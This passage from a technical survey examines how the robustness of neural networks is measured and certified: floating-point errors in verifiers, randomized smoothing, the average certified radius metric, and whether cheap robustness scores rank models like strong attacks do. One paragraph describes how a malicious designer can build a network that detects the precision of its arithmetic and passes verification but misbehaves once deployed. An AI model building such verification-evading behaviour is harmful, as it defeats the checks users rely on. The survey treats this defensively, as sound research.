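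A harder problem is that proofs are usually about a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the subtraction comes first. Graphics cards add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs, so the result can vary too.

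For an honestly trained network, rounding error mostly matters when the proof is close to failing. At a radius of 0.9999999, the proven margin of the two-unit network is 0.0000002, about the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 2, so rounding could erase it. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such failures by searching for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's results for a pretrained network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies the same problem for Lipschitz certificates.

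The competition also had to deal with this problem. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a problem's conditions by up to a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn a proof only if it met the conditions exactly when run in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results in other environments.

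A malicious designer can do much more damage by building a network that detects the precision or order of operations and changes its behaviour accordingly, as Szász and colleagues did. The sum above could serve as a detector because it equals 0 in one environment and 1 in another. A large weight on that unit could then flip the predicted class, so the network would pass verification over the real numbers but misbehave on most inputs once deployed. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable.

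Rounding every bound outwards, as carefully built verifiers do, does not fix this. It guarantees a correct bound on the real-number output, but the deployed network may add the same numbers in an order that the verifier does not cover. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary at random. One solution is to deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit that a proof can include. For a network from a trusted source, a simpler precaution is to accept a certificate only if the proven margin is well above the rounding error of the system that will run the network.

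## What does randomized smoothing certify?

Randomized smoothing certifies a new classifier built from a network, not the network itself. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the label the network predicts most often. The proof uses only how often the network predicts each label, so it works for any network, however large, and gradient masking does not affect it.

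Most later work uses the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) published in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The original network f is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when every coordinate of x receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If that class has a probability of at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g gives the same answer everywhere within an l2 distance of

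R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. A normal variable has a 0.977 probability of being less than two standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 97.7% of the votes therefore has a certified radius of 1.

### Why the votes are enough

Suppose class A wins with probability p at x, and an attacker changes the input by δ. The proof asks how many votes A could lose:

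1. The change moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ.
2. Many base classifiers would give A the same probability p at x. The one that loses the most votes for A after the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.)
3. A flat boundary with a share p of the votes on A's side is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from x.
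4. The move brings the centre closer to that boundary by at most the length of δ. A keeps more than half the votes as long as δ is shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The boundary in the linear example from the opening section is 1 unit from the point (2, 1), which is two standard deviations when σ = 0.5. The predicted class therefore gets 97.7% of the votes, and R equals the true distance of 1. The formula also gives the true distance of 0.625 in the steepening example, because the votes depend on where the label changes and not on how fast the margin falls.

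Real decision boundaries are curved, and g is usually robust somewhat beyond R. But Cohen and colleagues prove that p alone can't justify a larger radius, because for any perturbation larger than R, some base classifier with the same p would allow g's answer to change. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the network, such as a Lipschitz constant, which Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) add in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*.

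### Using the runner-up's probability

The formula above assumes the worst about the remaining votes, namely that they all go to one rival. If they are spread over several classes, a second version certifies more:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower bound on the winner's probability and p_B an upper bound on that of every other class. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.05, this gives 0.62, compared with 0.42 from the simpler formula. It can even certify a winner without a majority. If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.10, the radius is 0.29, while the simpler formula certifies nothing.

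The drawback is that the runner-up is not known in advance, so the bounds have to hold for all classes at once. The standard solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability by the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an overall error probability of 0.001 leaves one in a million for each class. Delattre and colleagues show with a counterexample that some earlier papers did this division incorrectly, so the error probabilities those papers stated did not hold. Delattre and colleagues instead use a first batch of votes to group the unlikely classes together, which leaves fewer bounds to compute. Most papers avoid the problem by using the simpler formula.

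### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from a sample of votes. The standard procedure of Cohen and colleagues takes four steps:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input and guess the winning class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
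4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

A certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of false radii over 10,000 test images is at most 10. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a deterministic method, argues that this rules out smoothing where guarantees must be absolute, which is fair if a user needs certainty. It also argues that lowering the error takes many more votes. That is overstated, at least when the votes are unanimous, because lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million then takes only twice as many votes for the same radius.

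The number of votes also limits the radius. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which is always below 1. These are the largest possible radii for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

| Votes, all for one class | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

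With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, even a network that gives the same answer to every input, and so has no adversarial examples, gets a certified radius of only 1.91. Ten times as many votes add less than 0.3. This limit explains why published curves of certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes, every network's certified accuracy is zero beyond a radius of about 0.95.

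With few votes, the bound can be very conservative. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 votes and reported certified accuracy up to 30 points below accuracy under attack, although the latter excluded inputs that the classifier got wrong even without an attack.

### What has to be deployed

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base network f. If f misclassifies a tiny region right beside an image, an attacker can reach it easily, but almost no noisy copies of the image land there. Those copies barely affect g's majority vote, so g may still have a large certified radius. Anyone who certifies g and then deploys f to save time has no guarantee.

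Every prediction by g requires a vote, though fewer votes are enough when no radius is needed. Cohen and colleagues describe a prediction procedure that abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 100 votes, it took 0.15 seconds per image and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of the images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can also force the prediction procedure to abstain without leaving the certified radius. In the linear example, a move of 0.9 towards the boundary leaves the winning class with 58% of the votes. The class still wins, as the certificate guarantees, but the procedure abstains on a typical result of 58 to 42 because the margin is too small at α = 0.001.

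### Accuracy, fairness and compute

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has an l2 length of about 28, while the certified radius is at most 1.91. An ordinary network can't reliably classify images with this much noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct class had a certified majority on only 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images when the network was trained on clean images, compared with 63.4% when it was trained on noisy ones.

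Accuracy falls as σ increases, even when the classifier is trained with noise. In the 2025 experiments described below, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images was 81.3% with σ = 0.25, 68.7% with σ = 0.5 and 51.5% with σ = 1.

Smoothing lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. Suppose there are two classes and one input coordinate t, and the network predicts A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier predicts A only between about −0.93 and 0.93. With σ = 1.5, the network predicts A for just 49.5% of noisy samples even at t = 0, so the smoothed classifier never predicts A. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* by Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) proves that bounded decision regions shrink in this way. On CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.12 to 1 lowered the accuracy of the best class from 93.4% to 72.8%, and that of the worst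 from 67.8% to 20.8%.

The computing time is easy to estimate because 100,000 votes take 100,000 runs of the network. In 2019 this took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours on one graphics card. Lin and colleagues measured 9.8 and 123.5 seconds on newer hardware, with a different ImageNet network. In their comparison, a 2024 method with more efficient confidence bounds cut the CIFAR-10 time to 1.2 seconds with almost the same certified accuracy. This method keeps the guarantee because its votes still come from running the network.

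Like any l2 certificate, this one is much weaker in l-infinity, especially for large images. For an ImageNet image of the usual size, an l2 radius of 0.5 only covers changing every colour value by up to a third of a step on the 0–255 scale.

### The average certified radius

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of R over a test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. It summarises certified accuracy across all radii, so researchers don't have to choose one radius.

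An advantage of counting errors as zero is that the ACR reflects lost accuracy. When Mohapatra and colleagues raised σ from 0.12 to 3 on CIFAR-10, the mean radius over correctly classified images rose steadily from 0.34 to 1.80, even though accuracy had collapsed at the highest noise level. The ACR rose from 0.28 to 0.51 at σ = 0.5, then fell to 0.32.

In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue that researchers should stop using ACR. They first prove that a classifier that always returns the same label can reach any ACR, given enough votes, because it has p = 1 everywhere, even though it is right about only one class.

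The theorem is correct but is not a practical concern on most datasets. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test set, a constant classifier scores 0.19 with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes. It would need more than 10⁵² votes per image to match the best trained networks, which score about 0.76.

The weight that ACR gives to easy inputs matters much more. Φ⁻¹(p) gets steeper as p rises from 0.5 towards 1. With σ = 1, a small increase in p raises the radius by about 2.5 times that increase when p is just over 0.5, but by about 300 times when p is 0.999. An increase that leaves p below 0.5 adds nothing. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore adds about as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, which turns a misclassified input into a correctly classified one.

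Rankings also depend on the number of votes. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class dataset with σ = 1. One always gives the same label, and the other labels each input correctly with p = 0.9.

| Votes per input | ACR, constant label | ACR, always right with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, and beyond 200 votes the constant classifier stays ahead. With 100,000 votes it scores about 1.91 against 1.27, although it misclassifies half the inputs. Scores from different numbers of votes are not comparable on real networks either. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) report that the ACR of a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25 fell from 0.435 to 0.206 when they used 100 votes instead of 100,000.

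### Raising the score on purpose

If ACR mostly rewards easy inputs, training mainly on easy inputs should raise it. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing ordinary noisy training in three ways. They dropped the images that were still hard for the network partway through training (20% of them for σ = 0.5), used the easiest ones more often, and replaced random noise with nearby noise chosen to cause errors. The table compares the result with ordinary noisy training and with CAT-RS, a 2023 method with the highest previous ACR in their comparison. All three used CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5.

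| Training | ACR | Certified at radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noisy training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method with the best ACR has the lowest certified accuracy at radii of 0 and 0.25. On ImageNet, the same approach without the second change achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's ACR improvement over ordinary noisy training. Earlier methods seem to have favored easy images too, though not explicitly. Judged by gradient size, easy images had less than half as much influence as hard ones on the weights of the ordinary network, but more than four times as much with CAT-RS.

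The separate results for each change complicate this account. With σ = 0.5, dropping the hard images alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 by only 0.3 points and raised certified accuracy at every larger radius in the table. Most of the damage to hard inputs came from the adversarially chosen noise. With σ = 1, however, dropping the hard images lowered accuracy at radius 0 by almost 5 points. So we can't tell from ACR alone whether a method has sacrificed hard inputs.

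Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress. The best certified accuracies in their ImageNet comparison, choosing the best method and σ at each radius, are well above those of 2019:

| l2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best in Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 55.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 27.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 20.4% |

All of these results are for the same architecture, ResNet-50. The gains are visible without ACR, which supports reporting certified accuracy at several radii. But of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results with their own models, Sun and colleagues found that seven based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

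### Reporting the distribution of p

Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set, measured with many votes. Anyone can then work out the certified accuracy for a different number of votes without running the network again. Suppose a user with σ = 1 is limited to 100 votes per image, accepts an error of 1% and wants a radius of 0.5. Certifying that radius requires a p of about 0.81. The network trained on easy images reaches this p on 31.6% of the test images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy.

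One network is better than another for any number of votes if more of its inputs lie above each level of p from 0.5 to 1. Often neither network meets this condition, but ACR still ranks one above the other. With σ = 0.5, for example, ordinary noisy training is the best of the methods compared for p up to about 0.65, while the network with the highest ACR is the worst for p below 0.75. A user who needs a single number can choose the radius that matters for the application beforehand and report certified accuracy at that radius.

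### Radii without a proof

Several methods keep the formula for R but break one of its assumptions, and the result is then no longer a certificate.

One such method chooses a different σ for each input, because inputs far from a boundary can tolerate more noise than inputs near one. But the proof compares votes at x with votes at x + δ under the same noise. If the classifier uses another σ at x + δ, we can infer little about its prediction there from the votes at x. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that several published methods did not account for this, so their reported radii were unproven.

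A valid version has to limit how fast σ changes. The limit is severe in high dimensions because nearly all noise vectors with a given σ have almost the same length, so even slightly different values of σ put the noisy copies in almost separate regions. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999, no certificate can cover a neighbouring point whose σ is more than about 5% smaller. For ImageNet the limit is 0.6%.

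Súkeník and colleagues built a method that stays within the limit and sets σ according to the input's distance from the nearest training images. It made the sharp drop in certified accuracy less severe and gave better results at low noise, but was generally worse with σ = 0.5. It did not significantly change clean accuracy or the accuracy gaps between classes.

Other methods predict the vote counts instead of collecting them. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a second network to predict from the clean image how 100,000 votes would divide. They put the predicted counts into the usual confidence bound and used 100 real votes only to check the winning class. This cut the time per image from 11.5 seconds to about 0.02 seconds, but collecting real votes to train the network took more than a week.

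The predicted radius was larger than the one from real votes for 19% to 23% of the test images, depending on σ and the size of the second network. On those images it was larger by 27% to 37% on average. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this does not prove it exceeded the true radius, because real votes give only a lower bound. But with 100,000 votes that bound is usually very close to the true radius. For the overestimated images with σ = 0.25, the average radius from real votes was about 0.53, which should be only 1% or 2% below the true value, so most of the excess must be error. The confidence bound does not cover this error, because it allows only for chance in a count of real votes, and the predicted radius did not come from such a count.

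Lin and colleagues say this method lacks formal guarantees, but their own method has a similar flaw. It approximates the network by a linear function around the image, uses that to derive a distribution of class probabilities, and draws its votes from this distribution. The confidence bound covers the error from drawing a limited number of votes, but not the error in the approximation. A linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, and the noise here is not small.

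For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the method's reported certified accuracy is 81.1% at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5. That radius requires the correct class to win at least 84% of the votes. But with real votes on a network trained the same way, the correct class had a certified majority on only 8.4% of the images. If both results come from the same network, as the setup suggests, most of the reported radii can't be certificates for its smoothed version. A fast prediction can still help decide which inputs to test with 100,000 real votes, as long as the radius comes from those votes.

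## Do the measures rank models in the same order?

Two measures can disagree about every distance and still put a set of models in the same order. That is good enough for someone who only wants to pick the most robust model. The usual way to compare two orders is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. Rank n models by each measure, let d be the difference between a model's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

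The rank correlation ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in one of two identical rankings lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9. In the comparisons below, ρ ranges from −0.8 to 1.

### All three ART metrics on one defence

Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting*, trained a network to tell which of 45 Raspberry Pi computers had produced a set of hardware timings. An attacker wants one device to pass for another. They compared the baseline network with a distilled version, a version trained on adversarial examples, and a version with both defences. For each one they reported all three ART metrics and the success rates of several targeted attacks:

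| Measure | Baseline | Distilled | Adversarially trained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER score (FGSM) | 0.0616 | 0.0613 | 0.0648 | 0.0639 |
| CLEVER, untargeted, l2 | 0.0056 | 0.0058 | 0.0045 | 0.0052 |
| CLEVER, targeted, l2 | 0.0218 | 0.0239 | 0.0210 | 0.0240 |
| Loss sensitivity | 5.14 | 4.79 | 6.84 | 6.78 |
| PGD success, limit 0.6 | 88.23% | 27.41% | 11.55% | 12.35% |
| FGSM success, limit 0.05 | 30.56% | 27.25% | 27.04% | 15.61% |
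| Boundary Attack success | 25.07% | 9.89% | 8.86% | 8.61% |

Higher is better for the ER score and CLEVER, and lower is better for the rest. Under PGD, the adversarially trained network is the most robust and the baseline is the least. The ER score gives nearly the same order (ρ = 0.8). Loss sensitivity and untargeted CLEVER both give ρ = −0.8 and rank the adversarially trained network last. Targeted CLEVER gives ρ = −0.2. With only four models, even a perfect match has a 1 in 24 probability of occurring by chance.

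Loss sensitivity is the easiest measure to fault. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues count its one-third rise after adversarial training as an improvement, but a higher value means a steeper loss, which is normally a bad sign. The rise may also be weak evidence about robustness in either direction. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about two points from 96%, so the network made roughly 50% more errors. Misclassified inputs have far larger loss gradients than correctly classified ones, so the extra errors could account for the rise.

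The ER score ranked the models almost correctly, but it rose by only 5% while PGD's success rate fell by seven eighths. If FGSM used a fixed perturbation size of 0.05, the rise shows only that the successfully attacked inputs had slightly smaller norms. If the size increased in steps of 0.05 until the attack succeeded, the rise could come from about 6% of those inputs needing one more step.

The differences in CLEVER scores are small compared with the spread between inputs, since the standard deviations are about as large as the means. If we treat the scores as independent, we would need about 125 inputs to establish the drop in untargeted CLEVER after adversarial training. We would need about 2,000 to establish the 10% rise in targeted CLEVER after distillation, which Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues cite as an improvement.

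But the PGD ranking isn't reliable either. On the adversarially trained network, a single FGSM step of 0.05 succeeded 27% of the time, while PGD with a limit of 0.6 succeeded less than 12% of the time. Any change that FGSM can make is also within PGD's limit, so the true success rate at 0.6 is at least 27%. PGD therefore missed many changes that work, which is a sign of gradient masking. The training method may be the cause, because the researchers generated the adversarial examples once and added them to the training data, whereas standard adversarial training keeps generating new ones against the current network.

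Some of the improvement is probably real, because Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, also succeeded less often. Loss sensitivity was therefore probably misleading here, but the attacks are too weak to show that CLEVER was. The paper says that seven of the eight attacks succeeded least often against the network with both defences, but its own table shows this for only three.

### Ranking inputs and ranking models

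A robustness score can be good at finding the fragile inputs of one model but bad at deciding which of several models is more robust. Suppose a score equals the true distance for model A but is three times the true distance for model B. It ranks the inputs within each model perfectly. But if the mean true distances are 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, the mean scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so B wrongly appears more robust.

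Something like this may have happened with the Adversarial Converging Time Score (ACTS), which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. ACTS divides the gap between the outputs for two classes by the rate at which that gap closes along the direction of an attack. The score is the smallest result across the most likely rival classes.

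In the linear example from the opening section, FGSM moves both coordinates equally, so the margin falls by 7/√2, or 4.95, per unit of l2 distance. The ACTS score is 5/4.95 = 1.01, close to the true distance of 1. ACTS uses only the slope at the original input, so it would overestimate the distance in the steepening example.

Wang and colleagues compared ACTS with CLEVER on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. They ran FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD with l-infinity limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3/255. For each combination, they plotted one histogram of scores for the images on which the attack succeeded and another for those on which it failed, then measured how much of the total area overlapped. With a good score, the histograms overlap little, because the images on which the attack succeeded all have low scores.

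The overlap was 0.9% to 10.9% for ACTS and 7.5% to 19.1% for CLEVER. ACTS was also faster, taking 0.04 to 0.13 seconds per image, compared with 196 to 331 seconds for CLEVER.

The speed advantage is clear, but the accuracy comparison is biased towards ACTS, which uses the direction of an attack to predict whether such an attack succeeds. CLEVER has no information about the attack. The overlap between the two histograms also depends on how many images the attack breaks. If a score were useless, the histograms would have the same shape, and the overlap would equal the share of images in the smaller group.

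| Network and attack | Useless score (approximate) | CLEVER, l2 | ACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, PGD at 0.1/255 | 22% | 12.0% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50, I-FGSM at 0.3/255 | 33% | 14.4% | 10.9% |

CLEVER is therefore well short of useless at ranking inputs, and ACTS's lead shrinks when the changes are larger.

Ranking the three networks is another matter:

| Network | Mean CLEVER score | Mean ACTS | Accuracy under PGD at 0.3/255 |
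|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.370 | 4.459 | 22.28% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.215 | 3.047 | 36.31% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.126 | 2.558 | 26.56% |

Wang and colleagues point out that the two scores rank the models in the same order. But both put VGG16 first, and VGG16 had the lowest accuracy under all three attacks at all three limits, even when measured as a share of its clean accuracy. Each score has a ρ of −0.5 with the attack results.

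A mean and an accuracy at a single limit can rank networks differently, as an earlier example showed, so neither ranking has to be wrong. ACTS also gives a fixed maximum score to inputs where the attack isn't closing the gap, which can raise its mean. Still, someone choosing a network would make opposite choices depending on which column they used.

### A shared trend across 18 networks

Weng and colleagues concluded in the original CLEVER paper that the score matches practical robustness well. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, covering 18 ImageNet networks from seven architecture families. They measured each network by the l-infinity distance found by I-FGSM, the l2 distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the l2 CLEVER score. They ran the attacks on 1,000 images and computed CLEVER on 100 of them.

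All three measures showed the same broad pattern, with AlexNet, an old and inaccurate network, at the robust end and NASNet, the most accurate, at the fragile end. Su and colleagues fitted a curve to each measure, in which robustness falls in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the error rate. On these curves, AlexNet is more robust than NASNet by a factor of about 3.4 for I-FGSM, at least 4 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and about 2 for CLEVER.

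This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the curves use only six of the 18 networks. These six are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network is both more accurate and more robust. Along such a frontier, robustness by definition falls as accuracy rises. Away from it, accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. A small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was more fragile on every measure than AlexNet, which had 56.9%. The study gives no rank correlation between the measures, so it supports a common trend but doesn't show that they rank the networks in the same order.

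The l2 results also depend on a questionable correction for image size. Su and colleagues divided each l2 distance by the number of pixels. But if every pixel changes by the same amount, the l2 distance grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so their division overcorrects. The same change per pixel looks 25% smaller on a 299 by 299 image, the size Inception-v3 uses, than on a 224 by 224 image. The correction therefore makes networks with larger inputs, including several of the most accurate ones, look more fragile. The I-FGSM result doesn't have this problem.

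The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack at a high confidence setting failed as a measure of robustness in the study. The setting requires the target class's logit to exceed all others by a given amount. At a setting of 40, the attack almost never succeeded on the same MobileNet, although that network was one of the most fragile by distance. Logits have different ranges in different networks, so a lead of 40 is much harder to reach in some than in others.

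### Agreement with a leaderboard

RobustBench makes it possible to test a cheap measure against AutoAttack on many models. Li, Chen and Ho (2023) did this in *GREAT Score*. Their score needs no attack and no gradients. It takes images from a generative model, runs the classifier once on each, and averages

√(π/2) · max(probability of the correct class − highest probability of any other class, 0).

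Li and colleagues describe this average as a certified lower bound on the mean l2 distance. This can't hold for classifiers in general, because the formula doesn't depend on how fast the outputs change. In the linear example, the two probabilities differ by 0.987, so the score is 1.24, but the true distance is 1. (The theorem assumes inputs between 0 and 1, but shrinking the example to fit would shorten the distance without changing the score.) The GREAT score is better understood as a measure of confidence.

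A confidence measure such as GREAT Score might still rank models well. On 17 CIFAR-10 models, its reported rank correlation (ρ) with RobustBench was 0.66, though the printed scores give 0.62. The two rankings differed widely for some models, including one that was 13th on RobustBench but second by GREAT Score.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the temperature to make the scores match the ranking by Carlini and Wagner distances as closely as possible. This raised ρ with RobustBench to 0.90. But it required running an attack on every model, which gives up much of the advantage of a score that is 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack. They chose the temperature using the same 17 models, so the result doesn't show how well that temperature would work on new ones.

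On five ImageNet models, the rank correlation ρ was 0.8, calculated from the scores in the table (one caption gives 0.9). A random ordering of five models would give a ρ of at least 0.8 about 7% of the time (8 of 120 orderings).

In the same study, the reference ranking itself changed with the l2 limit and the test images. AutoAttack's rankings of CIFAR-10 models at l2 limits of 0.3 and 0.7 had a ρ of 0.95. For ImageNet models, rankings from random samples of 10,000 test images had an average ρ of 0.91 with the ranking from all 50,000. The largest difference came when Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 500 generated images instead of the CIFAR-10 test set, which gave a ρ of only 0.73 with RobustBench. A new measure with a ρ of 0.9 may therefore match AutoAttack's ranking about as closely as AutoAttack rankings from different test conditions match each other.

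### When nearly every model scores zero

RobustBench models are mostly trained for robustness, but most networks in use aren't. A strong attack at a standard limit makes almost all their answers wrong, which creates a floor effect in robust accuracy. For example, if every input has a minimum distance of 0.5/255 in one model and 1.5/255 in another, the second model is three times as robust, but both have a robust accuracy of zero at a limit of 4/255.

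In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on images with text. AutoAttack reduced nearly all the models without robust training to below 10% accuracy. They therefore used weaker attacks for their main results, combining accuracy under FGSM with accuracy under PGD and dividing the result by clean accuracy. Across all models, this measure had a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.04 and 0.03 under AutoAttack. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.64.

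Weaker attacks do spread the models out, but not all of the spread is robustness:

| Models | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 19 ordinarily trained models | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| The same architectures, trained with the A1 recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 11 adversarially trained models | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A1 is a recipe with 600 passes through the training data and strong data augmentation, but no adversarial examples. On the weaker attacks, it looks almost as good as adversarial training. Hesse and colleagues suggest that it moves the decision boundaries further from the data. AutoAttack gives little support for that, and gradient masking seems a likelier explanation. (The adversarially trained models did better under AutoAttack than under the weaker attacks, which suggests that the tests used different perturbation limits, so only comparisons within a column are safe.)

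The choice of attack also changed which models came out best overall. Hesse and colleagues combine nine qualities, such as accuracy, calibration and robustness, into one score, measuring each in standard deviations from the average model. An adversarially trained model that scores 0.52 on the weaker attacks is about 3 standard deviations above the mean. Under AutoAttack it scores 0.68, which is about 21 standard deviations above the mean because nearly all the other models score near zero. All of the top five models overall had adversarial training under AutoAttack, compared with none under the weaker attacks.

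The study doesn't show whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Among recent models of similar size, transformers averaged 0.20 on the weaker attacks and convolutional networks averaged 0.11, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The AutoAttack column has the same two numbers, which is probably a copying error because the columns differ in every other comparison.

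A better way to avoid the floor is to keep the attack strong and lower the limit, or to measure distances instead of accuracy. Su and colleagues' main attacks succeeded almost every time on all 18 networks, so they had to use distances rather than success rates to tell the networks apart. An attack that is too weak causes the opposite problem. In the Raspberry Pi study, the l-infinity version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded between 8.3% and 8.5% of the time on all four networks, so its success rates don't show which network is best.

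### What a high correlation can validate

A high rank correlation shows that a measure requiring less compute can replace one requiring more on models like those tested. It doesn't show that the measure's values are accurate distances or valid bounds. Tripling every CLEVER score would leave ρ unchanged but push many scores above the true distance. A high correlation also doesn't show that either measure is right, since two measures that depend on gradients can both be wrong about a model whose gradients are masked.

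ρ also depends on the mix of models. Suppose a test includes five adversarially trained models and five ordinary ones, and every adversarially trained model is more robust than every ordinary one. A measure that ranks the adversarially trained models above the others but orders the models at random within each group would have an average ρ of 0.76. That is fairly high, but the measure is no use for choosing between two adversarially trained models. Computing ρ separately within each group would show this.

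The 17 CIFAR-10 models in the GREAT Score comparison were a harder test in this respect, because all of them kept at least 66% accuracy under AutoAttack. The uncalibrated score's ρ of 0.66 on those models is arguably better evidence of agreement than a ρ of 0.76 on a mixed set.

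## Do the measures work beyond image classifiers?

The measures so far rely on the assumptions that a norm describes the size of an input change, that the model has a useful gradient, and that failure means a change of label. Image classifiers fit these assumptions fairly well, but other models often violate at least one of them.

| Setting | Distance | Gradient | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular records | A norm ball contains impossible records | Available for neural networks | The label changes |
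| Tree ensembles | Same as for tabular records | Zero or undefined | The label changes |
| Text | Number of words or characters changed | Available only for word vectors | The label or answer changes |
| Object detection | Norm of the image change | Available | A box moves too far or disappears |
| Segmentation | Norm of the image change | Available | Too many pixels change label |
| Regression | Depends on the input | Usually available | The prediction moves too far |

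### Records that cannot exist

A table of loan applications might have columns for the loan amount and the applicant's age and home state. Neural networks often receive a category such as the state as a one-hot code. Each state has its own coordinate, which is 1 for the applicant's state and 0 otherwise. Changing the state changes two coordinates by 1 each, an l2 distance of √2, however similar the two states are. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that changes to numerical columns can fool the same model at much smaller l2 distances. An l2 limit below √2 therefore rules out every change of category, while a higher limit may let the numerical columns change by unrealistic amounts.

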